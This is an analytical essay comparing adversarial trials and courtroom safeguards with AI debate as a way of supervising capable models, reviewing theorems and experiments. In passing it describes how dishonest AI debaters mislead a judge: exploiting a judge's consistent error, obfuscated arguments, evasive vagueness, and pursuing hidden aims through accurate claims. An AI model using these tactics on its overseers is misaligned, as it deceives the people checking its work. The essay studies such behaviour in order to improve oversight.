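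He took the case of a reckless driver who has killed someone. The court must establish external facts, such as the car's speed and the state of the road, and internal facts, such as what the driver knew and intended. It usually has to infer the internal facts from the external ones. It must also decide whether the driving fell below the legal standard of care. A witness or a skid mark can establish the speed, but no further evidence will settle how careful a driver ought to be, and a court's answer to that is correct or incorrect only within a body of law. Devlin's argument applies best to external facts, because a searcher can miss them.

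Damaška also suggested that different legal systems may be trying to establish somewhat different realities. In some systems the parties control which facts the court has to determine, and in others the court does. Suppose both drivers in a civil case agree, for reasons of their own, that the traffic light was working. An adversarial court will normally accept this, but a court that controls its own inquiry could send someone to check. The adversarial court may therefore be right about everything the parties dispute and still be wrong about the accident.

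Damaška thought that such differences, and whether one side or both collect the evidence, matter far more than who questions the witnesses in court. He also explained that nobody can settle the argument by counting mistakes in real courts, because that would require knowing what happened in each case independently of the trial. It is more practical to test the conditions that partisan search needs, starting with whether the two sides are evenly matched.

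### Unequal sides in Philadelphia

Findley believes that American criminal courts seldom meet that condition. The state controls the crime scene and nearly all the forensic laboratories, while most defendants have little money to investigate anything. He cites a New York City study which found that appointed defence lawyers investigated 27% of homicide cases and 12% of other felonies, so most of these cases lacked Devlin's second searcher. Both sides can also keep most of what they find secret until the trial, which Findley calls "trial by ambush". A side that first hears of a witness in the courtroom has no time to investigate what is wrong with the testimony.

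It is hard to measure how much a better lawyer changes the result, because the best lawyers and the richest clients choose each other. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, studied Philadelphia, where the order of a list decided which kind of lawyer poor murder defendants got. From April 1993, a clerk logged these defendants and assigned every fifth one to the Defender Association, a nonprofit office of public defenders. Judges appointed private lawyers for the rest, and the county paid them. Anderson had once worked in the Defender Association's death-penalty appeals unit.

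Anderson and Heaton followed 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. The two groups were similar in age, race, neighbourhood and criminal record, as expected if assignment was effectively random.

| Outcome | First assigned to a private lawyer | First assigned to a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% |
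| Expected time in prison | 10.97 years | 9.81 years |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 38.4% |

These figures understate the effect of having a public defender, because many defendants changed lawyers. Some hired their own, and public defenders had to give up any case in which they had a conflict of interest. By the formal arraignment, an early hearing, public defenders represented 59.2% of the defendants first assigned to them and 15.5% of the rest, a difference of 43.7 percentage points. Anderson and Heaton compared defendants by first assignment, because the lawyer they ended up with depended partly on their own choices, and then scaled up the differences in outcomes. For life sentences the difference was 6.7 points, so having a public defender lowered the chance of a life sentence by about 6.7 ÷ 0.437, or 15 points.

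After adjusting for the defendants' backgrounds and charges, they estimated that a public defender cut the chance of a life sentence by 62%, the chance of a murder conviction by 19% and the expected time in prison by 24%. The estimate for murder convictions looks the least reliable. The raw gap was 2.2 percentage points, which chance could easily explain. That gap is a relative reduction of only about 9%, so the rest of the 19% presumably comes from the adjustments.

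The public defenders had far more resources than the private lawyers. They worked on salary, in pairs, with investigators and their own budget for experts. A private lawyer got a flat $2,000 for preparing a case that went to trial and for the first half-day in court. In federal cases where the death penalty was possible but prosecutors did not have permission to seek it, lawyers spent a median of 436 hours. For that many hours, the Philadelphia fee would come to less than $5 an hour. A full day of trial paid $400, so a lawyer could earn as much from five days in court as from all the preparation.

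Nobody knows what each defendant was guilty of, if anything, so the study cannot show that better lawyers led to more accurate results. Some of the benefit probably came from bargaining, since the public defenders' clients pleaded guilty more often. The study also did not compare either kind of lawyer with the prosecutors, who may have been stronger than both. But a defendant's guilt did not depend on his place in the clerk's log, so the two groups would have fared about the same if the courts had decided every case on its facts. The weak side in the search model, which finds the decisive fact only 40% of the time, seems a fair representation of a lawyer paid $2,000 for a case.

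### When the experts disagree

Evenly matched lawyers help little if the jury cannot tell which of them is right. Expert evidence is the hardest case, because jurors would not need an expert if they could judge the matter themselves. American courts rely on the opposing side to expose a bad expert, if necessary by calling an expert of its own.

Levett and Kovera tested this with a written trial transcript in *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors* (2008). They varied the quality of the research methods behind the defence expert's testimony, and whether the prosecution called no expert, a standard opposing expert, or one who addressed the defence expert's methods. The opposing expert made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony and no better at noticing the flaws. If opposition worked as the courts hope, jurors would have lost confidence only in the flawed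 research.

A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose jurors believe an expert 70% of the time, whether the testimony is sound or flawed, and an opponent lowers both figures to 50%. If four experts in five are sound, the share of experts the jurors judge correctly falls from 62% to 50%. If the opponent had instead made the jurors sensitive to flaws, so that they believed 70% of sound experts and only 30% of flawed ones, that share would have risen to 70%. General scepticism also helps a party facing a sound expert. That party can hire one of the agreeable experts Frankel described and return the jury to doubt without finding anything wrong with the evidence.

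In *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, Levett (2005) had found the same pattern in a simulated first-degree murder trial. Levett also tested changes meant to reduce the influence of jurors' attitudes and of the way experts' credentials are presented, and concluded that the changes needed more testing and that the safeguard "in its current form" was ineffective.

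A later experiment with 155 mock jurors had a better result. A forensic witness in a sexual assault trial gave invalid testimony about a hair comparison, and a defence expert successfully educated the jurors about it. The results may differ because jurors can easily follow the objection that a test is less precise than the witness claimed, but need some training to understand a flaw in a study's design. If so, an opponent helps when the jury can grasp the mistake once somebody points it out.

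A court can correct a mistake only if somebody notices it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera describes how this research began with the question of whether the quality of the science affects judges' decisions to admit an expert's testimony. If it does not, the lawyers have to catch the flaws. Kovera also asked whether lawyers know enough about good science to cross-examine an expert whose science is flawed, or even to realise that they should call an expert of their own.

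### What courts add to partisanship

No court relies on opposed advocates alone. The rules courts add are a fair guide to what lawyers and judges have found that opposed advocates cannot do by themselves.

Disclosure duties are meant to bring out facts that only the opposing side can find. Since the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland*, American prosecutors have had to give the defence any material evidence that favours the accused. The defence must often reveal an alibi before trial, and both sides usually have to hand over their witnesses' earlier statements, though often not until the witness testifies. Findley regards these duties as exceptions in a system that mostly permits secrecy. The duties are also hard to enforce, because the side that has to disclose a document may be the only one that knows it exists. Frankel wrote that prosecutors had fiercely resisted disclosure.

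Penalties for perjury help the judge to trust the evidence. Most of the economic models assume that parties can hide evidence but cannot forge it, and the threat of prison makes that assumption more realistic. The threat does little to prevent coaching, because a coached witness need not be lying. Findley cites an experiment in which witnesses' accounts shifted towards one side's interests after an interview with someone playing that side's lawyer. The rule against lawyers using perjured testimony is narrow because it covers only knowing use, and Frankel observed that "the lawyer's capacity for ignorance is large".

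Cross-examination is meant to help the judge or jury evaluate a claim they could not test themselves. Thomas explained that in England, an advocate who does not challenge a witness's evidence in cross-examination traditionally cannot ask the jury to disbelieve it later, so the witness always gets a chance to answer. But preparing witnesses can undo some of the benefit. In another experiment that Findley cites, warning prosecution witnesses to expect a hostile cross-examination made them more confident, especially when they were mistaken, which would mislead jurors who take confidence as a sign of accuracy. The method also depends on the people using it. Damaška recalled that a Croatian court tried letting the parties examine witnesses in the 1960s, after its chief justice came home from America impressed by cross-examination. The attempt was poorly prepared and ended in a "fiasco".

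Publicly funded defence is meant to make the sides more equal. About 95% of Philadelphia's murder defendants cannot afford a lawyer, so most of them would have no advocate without it. In February 2012 the city's courts raised the fee for the lead lawyer in a death-penalty case to a flat $10,000 and left other murder cases on the old scale. A flat fee, whatever its size, gives the lawyer no extra pay for spending more time looking for evidence.

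Findley proposed an optional procedure in which lawyers from an Office of Public Advocacy would take turns prosecuting and defending. In each case, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer would direct a single investigation together, and both would see everything it found. They would oppose each other only afterwards, when they argued about what the evidence meant.

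## The case that AI debate meets the conditions better than a trial does

The designers of an AI debate can make both advocates equally skilled, give them the same files and rerun the argument with the sides swapped, while courts have to work with the lawyers they can get. Supporters therefore think debate can avoid many of the faults that Frank, Frankel and Findley found in trials. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts debate "among the most promising candidates" for supervising highly capable systems. The supporters' case rests on a theorem about what a weak judge can learn from two strong debaters, and on a direct comparison with litigation.

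### Refuting and searching

In the longer OpenAI paper of 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei treated debate as a zero-sum game, in which anything that raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. Their proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater who expects a capable reply does best by telling the truth.

This is an assumption about refutation, whereas Devlin worried that a searcher might miss something. A debater refuting a lie already has what he needs to expose it, or can work it out, and only has to make the judge see it. In OpenAI's example, two debaters can't usefully argue about a coin flip if nobody ever reveals the coin. Irving and his co-authors hoped that trained debaters would try to uncover points their opponents had missed, which is close to Devlin's idea. Their theorem doesn't support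 that hope, because it assumes that both debaters find whatever there is to find.

### What a judge can decide with help

The theorem comes from complexity theory, which sorts questions by how much time or memory a computer needs to answer them. OpenAI imagined a computer program as the judge instead of a human, one that runs in polynomial time. For such a program, doubling the length of a question multiplies the work by at most some fixed factor, such as four or eight. A program that needs exponential time may have to double its work for each symbol added to the question, which soon makes longer questions impractical to answer.

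Working alone, the judge can answer the questions in a class called P, such as whether a given school timetable contains a clash. With one adviser who gives her a proof, she can also answer questions in a class called NP, such as whether a clash-free timetable exists for a large school. She might never find such a timetable herself, but she can check one that the adviser gives her.

Some questions have no short proof of this kind. For example, an adviser may think a certain opening move wins at Go when the number of turns is limited. Showing the judge the move doesn't prove that it wins, because that depends on every possible reply. Two debaters can settle this by playing the game. Alice makes the move, Bob makes his best reply, and they continue until the judge can count the score. A debate with one statement each settles questions of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that for question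 q, Alice has a statement x that the judge H accepts whatever reply y Bob makes.

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. PSPACE includes all of P and NP.

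OpenAI used the example of counting primes to show how little the judge has to do. A small version covers the numbers from 0 to 15, six of which are prime: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must split the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob then picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she divides it | Bob disputes |
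|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

The judge checks that the counts add up and that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. Dividing the ranges differently would not have helped her, because if a total is false, the count for at least one of its halves must be false too, and Bob can always trace the lie to a single number. If she had claimed six and given honest counts for each range, she would have been right about whichever of the sixteen numbers Bob led her to. For the numbers up to a billion, the debate takes about thirty rounds, and the judge still tests only one number.

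### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge always judges the last step correctly. OpenAI presented the results from complexity theory only as analogies.

In the prime-counting game, Bob always knew which half was false, so he must have counted the primes himself. If he had chosen at random, and only one half was false each time, he would have had a 1/16 chance of following the lie through four rounds and about a one-in-a-billion chance over thirty. Bob has to search before he replies, and the theorem's first assumption takes for granted that he succeeds.

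The second assumption is just as demanding. A judge might test numbers perfectly except that she always takes 91 for a prime, although it is 7 × 13. Alice can then add one to the true count of primes for any range that includes 91, and each time the range is split, assign the extra prime to the half that contains 91. Bob traces the lie to 91, the judge rules that 91 is prime, and Alice wins. Random mistakes about one number in a million would hardly matter, but a skilled liar can use a single consistent mistake to win.

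*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026) warns that the theorem guarantees only that a winning strategy exists, which is no help if the models never learn it. The theorem therefore does not by itself show that a person could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems.

Later theorems require less of the debaters. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side needs only polynomial work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the computation is. If a model drafted a long contract, a person would have to judge only a fixed number of its sentences. These results require debaters who can write out their reasoning in steps that people could check, given enough time.

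The debaters still need some way to find a false step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes an obfuscated argument as one where Alice divides a problem so that just one of her answers is wrong and neither debater can feasibly work out which. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by restricting the arguments that Alice may use. Suppose the judge will accept a statistical method if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If most papers don't support it, she must have misdescribed at least one-sixth of all the papers (2/3 − 1/2). If Bob checks a random paper from her two-thirds, his chance of catching her is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3), or 1/4. Ten independent picks would catch her at least 94% of the time.

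If Alice instead claims the support of only 50 papers out of 99, a single false one would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Li and colleagues propose rules that let Bob win by showing that her argument is too fragile. They proved that under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. However, the rules also prevent Alice from using a true argument that depends on every one of its parts. They also weaken the case for a partisan Bob, since a neutral auditor could pick papers at random just as well.

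### Whether it takes two

A judge does not always need two debaters to reach PSPACE. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, Adi Shamir showed in 1992 that a polynomial-time judge can settle the same questions by interrogating a single adviser of unlimited ability, whom she need not trust. Part of the gain from NP to PSPACE therefore comes from letting the judge ask questions instead of just receiving a proof, and not from adding a second debater.

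Shamir's method works only for tasks with a precise mathematical definition. A person's judgement of whether a contract is fair has no such definition, so a computer can only ask the person and record the answer. Complexity theorists call such a source of answers a black box, and Shamir's theorem fails when the task depends on one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that a judge could still check such a task efficiently if two advisers competed. This is probably the best theoretical reason for having two advisers, and it differs from Devlin's. A judge with little time needs someone to show her which step of a long argument to examine, and Bob has a motive to point to the worst one.

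Researchers have since tried to do without Bob. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) considers whether one adviser can be enough when a task depends on human judgement. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) credits Chen, Kalai and Xi with single-adviser methods for certain classes of such tasks, and limits its own methods to robust computations. Roughly, a computation is robust if a few wrong answers from the black box don't change the result. The extent to which AI supervision needs opposed debaters may therefore depend on how many important tasks are not robust.

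### A debate about handwritten digits

OpenAI tested the idea on images in 2018, when language models were too weak for a serious debate. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing genuine pixels until the judge had seen four or six. In an attempt to approximate the perfect play that the theorem assumes, the debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge.

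| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Honest side wins, liar can change answer | Honest side wins, liar commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to one digit at the start helped a great deal, because the liar could no longer switch to whichever digit the revealed pixels resembled. The improvement did not come simply from reducing ten possible digits to two, since in the last column the experimenters tried each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them beat the truth.

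Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8 was especially easy, probably because the rules let debaters show only bright pixels. The honest debater could not point to a dark spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. So even with near-perfect players and genuine evidence, a rule about what counts as evidence can favour one side.

The experiment compared debate with random pixels, which is a low standard. A helper known to be honest should do better by choosing all six pixels than by choosing three while a liar chooses the rest. Results with language models as judges have been mixed. In one condition reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. The drop could be due to chance.

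### Why not use a neutral AI?

Even if an honest helper would do better, it may not be possible to build one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explained why in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where they discussed their experiment with human debaters and compared AI debate with litigation. They acknowledged that an inquisitorial system, with its neutral magistrate, avoids many of the faults of adversarial trials. But an AI magistrate "would need to be directly incentivized to seek truth", and they were studying debate because nobody knew how to do that.

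The difficulty is that a supervisor may be unable to reward true answers over merely plausible ones. In *Writeup*, an account of their work at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues imagined hiring a physicist and paying for answers according to how good they look to a layperson. The physicist would have no reason to give anything better than lazy, plausible answers. A court can at least look for a magistrate who already cares about getting things right. An AI developer shapes a model's aims mostly by rewarding some outputs over others, so if the supervisor cannot tell a true report from a plausible one, training will favour plausible ones.

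This makes Dewatripont and Tirole's model more relevant to AI than to courts. Their lone investigator, who works only for his bonus, is a good stand-in for an AI trained on a supervisor's verdicts. If every available AI investigator is like him, two AI advocates should be compared with one self-interested investigator, and in the economists' model the advocates do better.

But debaters learn from the supervisor's verdicts too. Michael and colleagues show that developers cannot assume they have a neutral AI, but not that two partisan AIs will lead the judge to the truth. Debate has the advantage only if a person who cannot grade one report can still tell which of two opposed reports stands up to criticism. The argument is also weaker where developers can check answers directly. Li and colleagues point out that developers already train models on mathematical proofs and computer code that software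 can verify. A model trained to be right on such tasks might also investigate honestly where nobody can check, though this is not guaranteed.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct way to get a neutral AI, extending the plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The predictor would estimate the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed body of data. Before training, a separate process would label most of the data as claims somebody made, so that the predictor treats a sentence like "this drug is safe" as something to explain rather than as a fact. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on people, so the predictor should have no incentive to please or persuade anyone.

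This would be a serious rival to debate, but it is still a design. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling process must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. Their safety theorem depends on assumptions about training and doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A predictor also isn't a searcher in Devlin's sense, because it only answers the questions put to it, and some other program would have to decide which questions to ask.

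If no neutral AI is available, several biased ones may be a reasonable substitute. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, use the example of a doctor who consults AI models from different drug companies. Each model's aims include the patient's recovery, but each is also biased toward its own company's drugs. These biases cancel out across the companies, so the average of the models' aims matches the doctor's. Collina and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, competition between such models can serve the doctor about as well as a single model that fully shares her aims. This works only if the biases differ. If every company would rather sell a drug than recommend rest, averaging their models leaves that bias in place.

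### Which courtroom faults disappear

The clearest advantage of AI debate is that both sides can be equally skilled. Michael and colleagues suggested using the same model on each side, which would remove the kind of gap that separated Philadelphia's public defenders from its private lawyers. A debater may still gain from the speaking order. In the four-pixel game without commitment, the honest side won 51.0% of the time when it moved first and 68.4% when the liar did. Commitment reduced this difference from 17.4 percentage points to 2.9. OpenAI also suggested having both sides speak at once, or running each debate twice with the order reversed, whereas a court could not repeat a murder trial with the lawyers' positions exchanged.

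Identical models given the same files also have equal access to the evidence, so one side can no longer keep something like Frankel's unplayed tape recordings to itself. This works for evidence the developer can give both debaters, but it doesn't help with evidence that nobody has collected. Two copies of one model may also both fail to see why a document matters.

Cost is more complicated. Findley and Frankel criticised trials that take so long that people give up and settle. Michael and colleagues noted that a computer can run a very long debate cheaply. The judge's time is still expensive, however. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that a judge needs to inspect only a tiny part of the transcript. The number of bits she has to read grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed amount of reading. This is encouraging, but the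 proof applies to a formal model, and a person may need to read much more of an argument in English to understand the sentence in dispute.

OpenAI's rules let both debaters choose their own answers, even the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood, whereas one lawyer does in most disputes over facts. Michael and colleagues gave up this advantage in their experiment by assigning the sides, because they wanted to see whether judges could recognise the truth when someone was arguing against it. The drawback of free choice is that if both debaters give the same wrong answer, nobody challenges it, much as an adversarial court normally accepts that a traffic light was working when both drivers say so.

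Frank's complaint about distorted evidence still applies almost in full. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) showed that a debater can pursue a hidden aim even when every claim is accurate enough to pass and the verdict is correct. Suppose Alice could defeat Bob's proposal of Bali by truthfully citing either the late passport or the poor safety record of the only airline that flies there. If she has some reason to harm the airline, she will choose the second. In the paper's model, a debater can convey only a little extra information in each round, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Long debates may be cheap to run, but they give a debater more room to pursue a hidden aim.

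### Safeguards that courts have and debates could add

An AI debater can't be jailed for perjury, so designers have to make some lies impossible or useless. Michael and colleagues' software highlighted any passage that a debater copied word for word from the source, so the judge could trust that the quotation was genuine, although a debater could still quote a sentence out of context. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debaters had to mark their evidence and give the web address of its source, and the judging criteria penalised misrepresented evidence. In the mathematical debates of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge had instructions to reject any solution that cited an advanced result without proving it, in case the debater had invented the result.

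Cross-examination can go further with AI systems than it does in court. Barnes and colleagues found that in informal debates about physics, dishonest debaters often escaped by being vague. One pretended not to understand an awkward question about ice of uneven density and asked a new question instead. Others gave their words whatever meaning suited them at the time. The remedy was to let a debater question copies of the opponent, taken from the moment it made the disputed claim. The copies can't communicate with each other, so if they disagree about what the claim meant, the questioner can show the judge the contradiction.

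Courts come closest to this by questioning witnesses separately, but a witness has usually had months to settle on a story. People can only approximate the method, because nobody can restore a person's earlier state of mind. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda notes that more recent human experiments, including the one by Michael and colleagues, have not used the method, and asks researchers to find out whether its benefits hold up. OpenAI suggested letting each debater see the internal activity of its opponent's network from earlier turns, which is even further from courtroom practice. In principle, that would make a deliberate lie easy to discover, though the debater who found it would still have to convince the judge.

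None of these measures corresponds to the prosecutor's duty to disclose evidence that helps the defence, so AI debate relies on the opponent to find such evidence. A designer could require disclosure, but would then need a way to detect what a debater knew and left out. Another option is to reduce the rivalry. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers with different answers work together to narrow their disagreement to a point that a weaker judge can check. This raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average, and by up to 27.5% in some conditions. The method resembles Findley's proposal that prosecution and defence should investigate together and argue afterwards, except that the advisers also decide together what to argue about.

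## Do opposed debaters bring out evidence the judge would otherwise miss?

Most experiments on this question have used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, mainly old science fiction stories that the judges are unlikely to have read. People usually get the hardest questions wrong after skimming the story for 45 seconds, but right when they have unlimited time. Experimenters keep the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and assign a debater to each. The debaters can read the story. The judge cannot, or can only glance at it, so she depends on the debaters to show her the relevant passages.

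### Ninety seconds with the story

In an early experiment of this kind, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired experienced writers to defend assigned answers to questions about a story. Each writer wrote a short argument, picked one to three supporting passages from the story, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to look at the story. In some rounds they saw only the story, in others they also saw both writers' passages, and in others they saw the passages and the arguments.

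The workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the passages. Adding the arguments did not clearly help, and a quarter of the workers who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

The arguments did not help the judge, as the paper's title says. But two partisans, each looking for whatever favoured an assigned answer, picked passages that did help an impartial judge who was short of time. That is close to what Devlin thought partisans could do. However, the experiment did not test passages picked by a neutral reader, which might have helped just as much.

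The writers in that experiment never answered each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, and gave a smaller, more carefully chosen group of judges up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges who saw the story and the passages chose the right answer 74.8% of the time. Judges who also read the arguments and counter-arguments did so 72.2% of the time, a difference that chance could easily explain. Paying judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure made them more cautious, but the arguments still didn't help.

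### Hiding the story altogether

Michael and colleagues thought a judge who could skim the story might have had little reason to listen to the debaters, so in their experiment the judge saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. Nineteen people took part, twelve of them from New York University's debate team. The judge could question the debaters and decide when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered her score. A consultant could write twice as much per turn as a debater, so a round contained the same amount of text in both procedures.

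Judges were right in 84% of the human debates and 74% of the human consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the figures were 78% and 80%, which is not a reliable difference. GPT-4 was a poor advocate in 2023. About a third of what it quoted in debates was text it had already quoted, compared with 3% for people. It was also a poor liar, and an opponent adds little if the judge can already tell when a consultant is being dishonest. Judges were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

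Michael and colleagues then read the human cases in which the judge had been wrong. In 52% of the wrong consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent can repair this kind of omission, because he has read the same story and wants the judge to see what the consultant left out. But in 46% of the wrong debates, the honest debater had failed to make good use of evidence in the story. These percentages represent only 13 consultancies and 11 debates, out of about 25 wrong verdicts of each kind.

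The debates revealed an average of 3.5% of the story to the judge, compared with 5.8% for the consultancies, so their benefit did not come from showing more of it. Michael and colleagues suggested that a consultant has to back up every claim with quotations because the judge has no other reason to believe it, whereas a claim in a debate gains credibility when the opponent doesn't dispute it. If so, part of the benefit came from what the opponent chose not to dispute. But a judge who accepts an undisputed claim assumes the opponent would have found and mentioned any flaw in it, and in those 11 debates the honest side had missed or misused something important.

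### More persuasive debaters

A few months later, AI debaters did much better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write sixteen versions of each argument. A second copy of the model, which could not see the story, then picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. The table compares their results with the earlier ones.

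| Experiment | Debaters | Judge | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 76% |

When Khan and colleagues' judges saw only the question and the two answers, the humans were right 60% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 48%. Debate made both much more accurate.

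They also compared debaters of different strengths, using weaker models and varying the number of drafts. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Both procedures selected drafts for how well they would persuade the judge. In debate, this helped the side with the right answer more, and the stronger debaters also used more genuine quotations. In consultancy, it mostly helped consultants defending a wrong answer, since the judge heard nothing from the other side. These results are encouraging for debate, but picking the best of sixteen drafts optimizes for winning much less strongly than training does, so they don't settle what training would do.

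Human judges still gave 161 wrong verdicts out of 953. In 74% of the wrong consultancies, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from the consultant. Khan and colleagues pointed out that a judge who is shown no contrary evidence cannot tell whether the consultant is hiding some or none exists. In 67% of the wrong debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, often leaving out a passage that clearly proved that debater's case or disproved the opponent's. The debaters missed these passages even though they had the whole text and every reason to use it, contrary to Macaulay's certainty that no important consideration would escape two opposed advocates.

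Another test separated the quotations from the arguments around them. An AI judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote from the story, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Being able to argue helped the debater with the wrong answer, who could explain away awkward passages or make things up. Of 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on the quotations. Two years earlier, Parrish and colleagues had similarly found that passages helped and arguments did not.

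### When the judge can read everything

Suppose a judge has to say why a captain turned his ship round, and one sentence near the end of the story gives the reason. If she can't read the story, she can only guess until a debater quotes that sentence, though a good search tool could also have found it for her. The quotation would only save her some reading if she had the story herself. Debaters can also help with a capability gap, for example by pointing out a flaw she has overlooked, and that help should remain when she can read the whole text. Experiments without hidden text therefore give some idea of how much of debate's benefit comes from retrieving text.

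Khan and colleagues reported little benefit in such cases. When Claude 2 judged debates between stronger GPT-4 debaters on sets of questions such as MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge, it did no better than when it answered alone. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten sets of questions, it did worse on all but one than when it answered directly. Debaters can't bring out evidence they don't have, and when Khan and colleagues tried very hard science questions, they had the impression that the debaters didn't know enough to make a persuasive case.

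Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, made the comparison on a larger scale at Google DeepMind. They used nine sets of questions. In three sets, only the debaters could read the article that contained the answer. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and models of equal or lesser ability judged.

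Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. The more demanding comparison was with a judge who simply answered the question herself. On the tasks with a hidden article, debate beat a judge working without the article, except for the weakest judge, which gained nothing. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the results were:

- GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate than alone.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no reliable difference.
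- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, also did better alone.

A good part of debate's benefit in the story experiments seems to have come from retrieving text the judge couldn't see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) interpret the earlier results the same way in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. But the tasks without hidden text also differ in subject and difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the text. Kenton and colleagues also suspected that their judge models had far more practice at answering questions than at judging debates, which would make debate look worse than it is. An ideal experiment would use the same questions and the same judge, and change only whether she can see the text.

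### Gaps in what the judge can work out

Later experiments have found some benefit even when the judge has all the material. Elasky and colleagues gave the judge the whole problem and the whole proposed solution, and a critic still helped in the three of five model pairings where it was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the mathematical debates of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, extra turns helped a weaker judge more. A deliberately weakened judge that also read the first debater's reply to its critic was nearly as accurate as a standard judge that read only the solution and the criticism. Because the judge already had the material, these gains come from debaters noticing things in it that the judge missed, rather than from retrieval.

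This supports a version of Devlin's claim in which the searchers are looking for mistakes in a proof or a computer program. But a neutral checker could look for the same mistakes. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the critic was free to agree with the solution, so it was more like a reviewer than an opposing advocate.

Debates before people unfamiliar with the subject are an intermediate case. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments before judges with no expertise. The debaters knew a great deal that the judges didn't, though they had no hidden document. The experimenters arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the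 debate and 57.6% after it. With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

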